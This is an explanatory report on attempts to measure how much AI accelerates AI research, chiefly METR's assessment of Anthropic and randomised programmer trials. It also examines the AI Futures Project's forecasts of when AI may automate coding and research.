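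## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

In the feedback models, the date of AGI depends heavily on how much AI speeds up research, which people are already trying to measure. In the most thorough attempt so far, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Anthropic staff say that AI makes them about twelve times as productive, while in a 2025 experiment AI slowed programmers down. These figures conflict partly because they measure different things.

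### Personal productivity, research uplift and overall pace

Suppose a researcher uses AI to make a chart in 20 minutes that would take her eight hours by hand. AI has made her 24 times as fast on that task, but she would never have spent eight hours on this chart. If the chart is worth only as much as half an hour of her ordinary work, she has produced 1.5 times as much value as she ordinarily would in 20 minutes.

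Research uplift is how many times as much work a researcher gets done with AI help as without it, across her whole job. If programming took half her time, and her work still needs the same mix of programming, reading and planning, having AI write the programs instantly would at most double her output.

The overall pace at which a company's models improve rises by less than research uplift, because researchers also need chips for their experiments. Thomas Kwa of METR uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

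speed of research = (research uplift)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

With the same chips, doubling every researcher's output makes research only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponents behind this estimate are a guess, and the gain is smaller if chips matter more than assumed.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on a study of the company from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and records of spending on AI agents, but withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. METR staff also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

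The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

METR's figure is higher than the estimate of 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. The table adds the alternative analyses that Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports.

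| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models, METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's estimate with Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 times |

METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the staff on the project hold this view, but some disagree. The staff had expected a smaller speedup or none, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on compute as well as researchers.

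METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. Its tentative estimate is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one:

2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

AI would then make Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Employees told METR that the speedup comes mainly from AI assisting people rather than doing research on its own, though METR saw signs that autonomous work will soon matter more.

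METR also looked for anything that might stop progress within the next 12 months, such as limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments. It found no significant obstacle. But its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's broad conclusions are that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, that AI is the main cause, and that progress could accelerate further. All three rest partly on the removed evidence. The doubling is the easiest to check, because METR could publish a graph of AECI scores. The claim that progress could accelerate further is the hardest to check because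 Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Zvi notes.

Readers might not reach a firm conclusion even with the missing pages. METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR also admits that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the deletions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research.

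He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan said that recent gains have come mainly from algorithmic progress, which agrees with METR's finding about compute. His statement doesn't show whether the better algorithms came from AI, more researchers or both.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had a reason to welcome a finding of rapid progress because it was about to list its shares, but its own public estimates had been lower. In April it said the acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI. In August it said AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026).

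METR thinks the August report understated the acceleration. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The figure of 1.7 calculated above would still be consistent with "not yet twice as fast", but present measurements are too imprecise to distinguish 1.7 from 2. A company that ties its safety measures to a doubling in speed may therefore not know when it has reached that point.

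### Other explanations for the acceleration

Anthropic may have been catching up with OpenAI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the best scores on the ordinary Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models. That speedup came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Each company has therefore doubled its pace once, which does not mean the industry's leading edge has doubled its pace twice. Anthropic's doubling could be the same improvement in reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

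Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the first half of this argument. It finds strong evidence that progress accelerated on three of four capability measures, and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models. Nobody credited AI assistance for the 2024 speedup, because agents were not yet good enough to help much.

METR acknowledges as a limitation that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make later growth look like a larger acceleration. Its estimate also drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, as one would expect if some of the 1.9 came from catching up.

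If Anthropic adopted a better method once, its scores should rise at a faster but steady rate. If better AI keeps speeding up the research, the rate should keep rising. The unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, which gives some support to the second explanation. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. Both inferences are based on a handful of models with large margins of error.

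Another possibility is that Anthropic built a bigger model. Mythos Preview scored far above its predecessors, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that it belongs to a new tier, larger than the company's Opus models. A jump of that kind could be temporary. METR replies that training compute did not grow faster than before, but outsiders have little data to check this. When dprkay redrew the graph with a one-off jump at Mythos, the growth rate afterwards was still 1.63 times the earlier one. On these data, a jump can explain only part of the acceleration.

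Anthropic may also tune its models more closely to the benchmarks it uses itself, which would raise their AECI scores without improving their other work as much. This can't be the whole explanation, because nostalgebraist finds the same change of pace in Epoch AI's public index, without any internal models. However, developers can train for public benchmarks too. METR acknowledges that AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers and so may overstate progress, but notes that the index has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

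The last explanation is that Anthropic put more into its research. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. To explain an acceleration, however, staff numbers must have started growing faster, since steady growth in staff normally accompanies steady progress. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year. Suppose Anthropic moved from the bottom of that range to the top while its compute kept tripling each year. By Greenblatt's formula, research effort would then grow as follows:

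1.5^0.55 × 3^0.45 ≈ 2.05 times a year before

2^0.55 × 3^0.45 ≈ 2.4 times a year after

In the standard growth model, that change would eventually make progress about 22 per cent faster (the ratio of the logarithms of 2.4 and 2.05). Faster hiring could therefore explain about as much as METR leaves for causes other than AI, but not a doubling of the pace. Exceptionally good recruits, or a sudden increase in chips for experiments, could explain more. One of the researchers METR quotes favoured a cause unrelated to AI, and Anthropic removed the description of it.

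### Randomised trials with programmers

Trials avoid many of these problems by randomizing when people may use AI. In early 2025, METR had experienced open-source programmers list the tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

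METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR's follow-up of February 2026 gives these results:

| Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, ten original programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

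The later results lean towards a speedup, but both intervals include no effect. METR thinks the estimated speedups are probably too low, because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who did kept some tasks out of the trial. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to keep people.

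A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if programmers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each without it and two hours each with it. AI cuts her total from 80 hours to 44, a saving of 45 per cent. If she keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find that AI saves her no time.

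The first trial still gives good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. But it is poor evidence about how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic in late 2026, because researchers there use much better models and have had far more practice with them.

### What employees report

In a March 2026 survey of Anthropic employees, the median respondent said AI raised their output fourfold. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what employees had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Mythos 5.

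METR treats the October answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and one person's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company. In a May 2026 review, METR had already criticised an earlier survey that Anthropic used to argue that one of its models was low-risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

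Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a way to make such claims precise. If AI quadruples the staff's productivity, Anthropic should be equally happy to give up AI and have every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings. It says AI was very unlikely to be that useful already. By Greenblatt's formula, a twelvefold uplift would make research almost four times as fast with the same chips. METR measured about half that pace, so the twelvefold figure probably describes the tasks people give to AI rather than all their work.

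METR's May 2026 survey asked separately about speed and the value of the work done. Respondents reported a median speedup of three times, but an increase in value of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even the lower figures may be too high, and METR's staff, who know the earlier trial well, gave lower answers than other people. Shortly before the Mythos announcement in April, an outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* put the speedup in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

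### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor to Anthropic's software merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Kwa estimates what the increase implies for research uplift. These are his own conclusions, and others at METR disagree with them. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code, and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In the simplest economic model, uplift is the increase in code raised to the power of that share:

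8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This model assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work, such as planning experiments. Nobody knows how well it can, but the answer hardly affects the result:

| How well code replaces other work | Speedup in coding | Time now spent coding | Research uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poorly | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (the simplest model) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
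| Well | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If extra code is of little use without other work, researchers will move their time away from programming. Producing eight times as much code would then require AI to have made programming enormously faster, which leaves them plenty of time for everything else. If extra code is very useful, they will spend most of their time on it, and a much smaller speedup would explain the same output. The larger programming speedup in the first case almost offsets the lower usefulness of extra code, so the overall speedup of research is similar in both cases.

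The larger uncertainty is whether a line of code is as useful as it used to be. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. From that, Kwa gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1, using a version of the model in which AI helps less with important code. Staff may also write code that is barely useful, like the eight-hour chart, or write more code because coding has become fun. He settles on about 2.5.

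Wordier code is unlikely to explain most of the increase. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa doesn't think the newer models are much wordier.

His estimate also agrees surprisingly well with METR's study, given that his starts from lines of code and METR's from benchmark scores. By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.5 to 2.8 makes research 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast with the same chips, and METR's figures imply that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. The agreement is partly luck, because the code figures come from the spring and METR's from October, and slightly different exponents would make the two estimates disagree.

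Anthropic has published other signs of how much research AI can do. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code, and that its success rate on the hardest and vaguest coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A computer can measure the speed of code exactly, and the company's real training code presumably has much less room for improvement, so this result doesn't mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times as fast.

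### OpenAI and Google

If AI assistance is the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, other companies with similar models should also be speeding up. The evidence from OpenAI is mixed. On a measure similar to AECI, the company found only a small recent increase in how fast its models are improving, which fits nostalgebraist's view that OpenAI's speedup came in 2024.

But OpenAI's pretraining has improved much faster this year. The company published the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast.

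AI assistance might explain this change, but larger training runs might too. Reasoning training can't, because it comes after pretraining. A sevenfold change in the loss also doesn't mean that OpenAI's research is seven times as fast, because the same improvement in loss doesn't always produce the same gain in ability, as GPT-4.5 showed.

OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards its target of an AI researcher by March 2028. In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration. This could be consistent with METR's findings at Anthropic, where people still direct the research and AI mostly assists them. But if Google's researchers had gained as much from AI as Anthropic's seem to have, the whole process would probably have sped up noticeably. Either Google uses AI less effectively in its research, or its test for acceleration is stricter, or less of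 Anthropic's speedup comes from AI than METR believes.

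## Models that combine the evidence into a date

To turn METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research into a date for AGI, a forecaster also needs a model of how capable AI must be to take over the research, and how fast it will reach that level once it is helping. The best-known such models come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In November 2026 its forecasters said that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027, about three years earlier than one of them had expected that summer.

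### How trends become dates

The group's current model is a loop:

1. Effective compute sets capability. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In August 2026 the model had the best systems at 161 points, gaining 15 a year.
2. Capability automates coding. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.
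3. Capability also improves AI's research taste, its skill at choosing which ideas to try.
4. More coding and better taste speed up the search for better algorithms, within limits that depend on human staff and chips. Effective compute then grows faster, and the loop repeats.

Nobody knows the right numbers for these steps, so each forecaster gives a range for each. A computer draws a value from each range, runs the loop and records the dates, then repeats this many times. The spread of dates is the model's forecast. Each forecaster then adjusts this forecast by hand. Brendan Halstead, for example, cut the model's 70 per cent chance of automated coding by January 2030 to 60 per cent, because he thought the forecast was too confident.

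The forecasts concern three milestones:

- **Automated Coder (AC):** the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it can automate all white-collar work.

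Only TED-AI is a form of AGI, and it requires far more ability than Legg's minimal AGI. An AI could replace every researcher at Anthropic and still be bad at other work, such as law.

### How much AI is enough to automate coding

The hardest parameter to set is how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. At first the forecasters used METR's time horizons, estimating how long a task AI must be able to complete before it could replace engineers. In December 2025 Kokotajlo's median estimate was three years of human work, while Lifland's was about 125 years. Lifland confirmed his figure to a reader of the AI Futures Project blog.

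The effect of this disagreement depends on the shape of the curve. The table starts from an 80 per cent horizon of seven hours in late November 2026 and a first doubling time of four months. It is a simplified illustration, not the group's own calculation.

| Horizon needed | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | August 2029 | October 2028 |
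| 125 years | December 2031 | July 2029 |

The stricter requirement delays the Automated Coder by 28 months if the doublings are steady, but by only nine months if they keep getting faster. A forecaster who assumes they will keep getting faster can therefore be very wrong about the requirement and still get nearly the same date, so that assumption is more important to examine.

One reader, a physicist, called the accelerating curve "unphysical". He argued that an engineer does at most about ten years of actual programming in a career, so an AI that reliably completed ten-year tasks would already be superhuman. He added that chess programs surpassed people without being able to solve infinitely long puzzles. Kokotajlo answered with a toy model in which the horizon becomes infinite once AI gains as much from each extra hour of work as a person does. He accepted that a steady curve with a lower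 requirement was also reasonable, and the forecasting model lets users choose that option.

Epoch AI tested curve shapes by fitting each one to part of the data and checking how well it predicted the rest. On the three measures that had accelerated, including METR's 50 per cent horizon, a slower steady trend followed by a faster one predicted best. This favours a single change of pace over a curve that keeps bending upwards, but it can't rule out a curve that starts bending later, when AI does more of the research.

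Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reduced their reliance on time horizons by adding two other methods. The one they prefer uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the amount above 1. Kokotajlo's medians in August were an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of five months for the amount above 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19:

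log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. The present uplift is uncertain, but assuming it is 1.2, the top of the range from METR's latest trial, delays the date by only a year. The other new method uses the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The forecasters guess how much the leading company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder.

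In the full model, all three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him more confident. But he chose the inputs for all of them. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously chosen inputs that favored their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift numbers. Agreement between the methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be.

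### From AI 2027 to the summer of 2026

AI 2027, which the group published in April 2025, is a story with two endings about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents speed up its research until AI surpasses people in 2027. The authors' median forecasts were later than 2027, though many readers took the title as their forecast. According to the launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved to 2028 during the writing, and other authors' medians ranged from later in the 2020s to the early 2030s. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year, and the post suggests reading the scenario as faster than about 80 per cent of possible futures. FutureSearch, which helped write the underlying forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the others expected, according to a page saved by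 Longterm Wiki.

A scenario that always assumes the most likely next step tends to reach AGI earlier than the median forecast would. Suppose AGI requires three advances, one after another. Each is most likely to take one year, but the median is a year and a half because some advances take much longer. The scenario reaches AGI in three years, while the median for the whole sequence is at least four and a half.

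| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), TED-AI (Lifland) | 2028 | About 2031 |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, in large part because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る* (一色, 2026) gives the published dates as May 2031 for an Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. According to Longterm Wiki, several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Washington Post, exaggerated the delay by comparing the old most likely year with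 the new medians.

Lifland's forecast had changed a lot, though. According to Longterm Wiki, his median date for TED-AI was about 2060 in 2021, 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 in January 2026.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to four because METR had enlarged its test and new models had continued the fast trend. He also cut the horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change, which was based on judgement rather than measurement, brings the date forward by about six months at four months per doubling.

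In August the forecasters described their timelines as only slightly shorter. From then on, all their forecasts also assume that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Some forecasters had already been assuming that nobody would deliberately slow AI down, although their published notes implied that the forecasts allowed for a deliberate slowdown. Comparisons with earlier forecasts are therefore a little unreliable.

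The medians also don't show how unsure some of the group were. Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 90 per cent chance by October 2070, whereas Kokotajlo gave a 90 per cent chance by April 2030. Lifland had moved the model's forecast later to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet. He had done the same with the AI 2027 model, choosing 2030 for a similar milestone when the model gave December 2028. In August he still thought 2030 looked like the better estimate.

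### How AI 2027 has scored

The forecasters grade the scenario by comparing the speed of real progress with the speed it described. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 they estimated real progress at about two-thirds of the scenario's speed. In August they raised the estimate to 70 to 90 per cent. If the scenario reaches a milestone 20 months after April 2025, real progress at 75 per cent of that speed would take 27 months, until July 2027. On that basis they calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

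An average speed is hard to interpret because the scenario's predictions cover very different things. In February the effect of AI on research was 17 per cent of what the scenario had predicted for that point, while benchmark scores and data-centre construction raised the average. The forecasters later said that part of the shortfall arose because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. Revenue was behind schedule in February but has since overtaken the prediction.

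The scenario's section for early 2026, "Coding Automation", described events well, and its estimate that China's best models would be about six months behind was close. The section for mid-2026 was less accurate. China had not merged its AI projects, and American companies had not reached the security level it described. The largest error was the prediction that AI would be more on people's minds, since the survey the forecasters had chosen showed no rise.

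Authors may grade their own work generously, but the larger limitation is that the scenario's boldest claim is about 2027. The scenario could be right about coding agents in 2026 and wrong that automated research soon leads to AI that surpasses people at everything.

### The November update

METR's report of 5 November implied that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In February, this speedup had been the measure of AI itself that the scenario predicted least accurately. Either AI's effect on research grew extremely quickly in those nine months, or at least one of the February and November estimates was badly wrong.

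The August model put the chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 in November at less than 4 per cent, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. In August, one of Kokotajlo's inputs was a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI made research staff 1.7 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, that makes a company's research only 1.3 times as fast with the same chips, and a speedup of 1.7 requires staff to be about 2.6 times as productive.

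The surprise also concerned the assumption that had pushed the dates back in December 2025, when the group lowered its estimate of the speedup before full automation. The first detailed outside measurement suggests that the new estimate was too low.

The forecasters responded by estimating the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
| --- | --- |
| August model, keeping only runs that match a speedup of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |
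| Recent improvement in AI's research taste, continued at the same rate | July or September 2027 |
| Growing effect of each ECI point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's own chart of how far AI has automated its research tasks, continued | Late 2027 |
| Staff's reported productivity gains, continued | Mid-2028 |

The third row has two dates because the result depends on when AI began to help. If staff reports of earlier gains are right, the method gives December. If AI hardly helped until a year ago, its effect must have risen more steeply, and the method gives July.

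Most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further speedup from automation, so their dates will be too late if that speedup happens. They also rely heavily on data from one company, Anthropic, and some rely on staff impressions that METR considers very weak evidence. If Anthropic is unusual or its staff exaggerate, several of the methods will be wrong at the same time.

The authors concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and each gave a chance between 35 and 65 per cent that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so the overall chances are lower.

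### What filtering can and cannot repair

A standard way to update a model on a new observation is to keep only the runs that match it. If the model's structure is right and only its settings are uncertain, this removes the settings the evidence contradicts. It also keeps the settings consistent with one another, which a forecaster who adjusts each number separately might fail to do.

Filtering cannot add a cause that the model lacks. The surviving runs have to produce a speedup of 1.7, usually through a high level of AI research taste. In the median surviving run, AI already matched a median human researcher's taste in September 2026. If Anthropic's speedup came from something else, these runs reproduce it through the wrong cause, and their later dates are not trustworthy.

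The evidence on this point is mixed. In preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, an outside group, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic's employees told METR that AI was mainly assisting people, which would be less likely if AI could already choose experiments as well as they do.

A surprise should also lower a forecaster's trust in the whole model. Suppose she thought it 80 per cent likely that the model was roughly right. The model gave the observed speedup a 4 per cent chance, and she thinks it would have had a 15 per cent chance if the model was missing something important:

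0.80 × 4% = 3.2%

0.20 × 15% = 3.0%

The two explanations are now almost equally likely, so her confidence in the model should fall from 80 to about 52 per cent. Filtering skips this step because it assumes the model is correct.

Filtering on 1.7 also treats METR's central estimate as exact, although METR gave a wide range. Suppose the model initially assigned a 20 per cent chance to a true speedup near 1.3 and a 4 per cent chance to one near 1.7, and METR's findings are three times as likely if the true speedup is 1.7. The odds are then 20 to 12 in favour of 1.3, so the smaller speedup is still more likely.

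A single observation also gives little information about how fast the speedup is growing. When Lifland and colleagues required the runs to match an estimate of 1.2 for May as well, the predicted dates moved later, because the speedup in many of the surviving runs had been growing more steeply than the two estimates imply. The forecasters looked for reasons why their model had failed instead of simply adopting the February date. They reached no firm conclusion, so it isn't yet clear whether the model needs different settings or a different structure.

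### Forecasters who moved less

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings, then became less comfortable with them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR studied only how AI speeds up AI research. People with long timelines often accept that AI will automate that work but expect the delay afterwards, because developers will still lack data from other fields. METR's report has no evidence about that later stage, so it gives those people little reason to expect TED-AI sooner. The objection is strongest against the 35 to 65 per cent forecast, which leaves at most a year, and probably only months, between a Superhuman AI Researcher and TED-AI.

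Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic's researchers got more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that is a different use of chips. If AI caused half of the acceleration instead of 80 per cent, progress without AI would have risen to 1.5 times the old pace, and AI's contribution would be a factor of 2 / 1.5, or about 1.3. That is close to what Greenblatt had expected, and much closer to what the August model predicted.

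Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticizes forecasts based on task length because the tasks AI completes reliably at OpenAI and Google are far shorter than those forecasts imply. His criticism most weakens the original scenario and the models up to April 2026. It weakens the November dates less because most of them come from other measures, although those measures still rely on benchmarks with checkable answers.

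Thomas Kwa of METR had already built a simpler version of the AI Futures Model, with only eight parameters. METR published it in February 2026, and it projected that 99 per cent of AI research would be automated in about 2032. With fewer parameters, an author has fewer chances to steer the result, but this model was published before most of the surprises of 2026.

Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent, though not far below. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks the AI Futures Project moved in the right direction but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than possible. His own forecast changed little in November.

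The November forecast is early even among people who worry most about AI. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most of the AI safety community still thinks the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.
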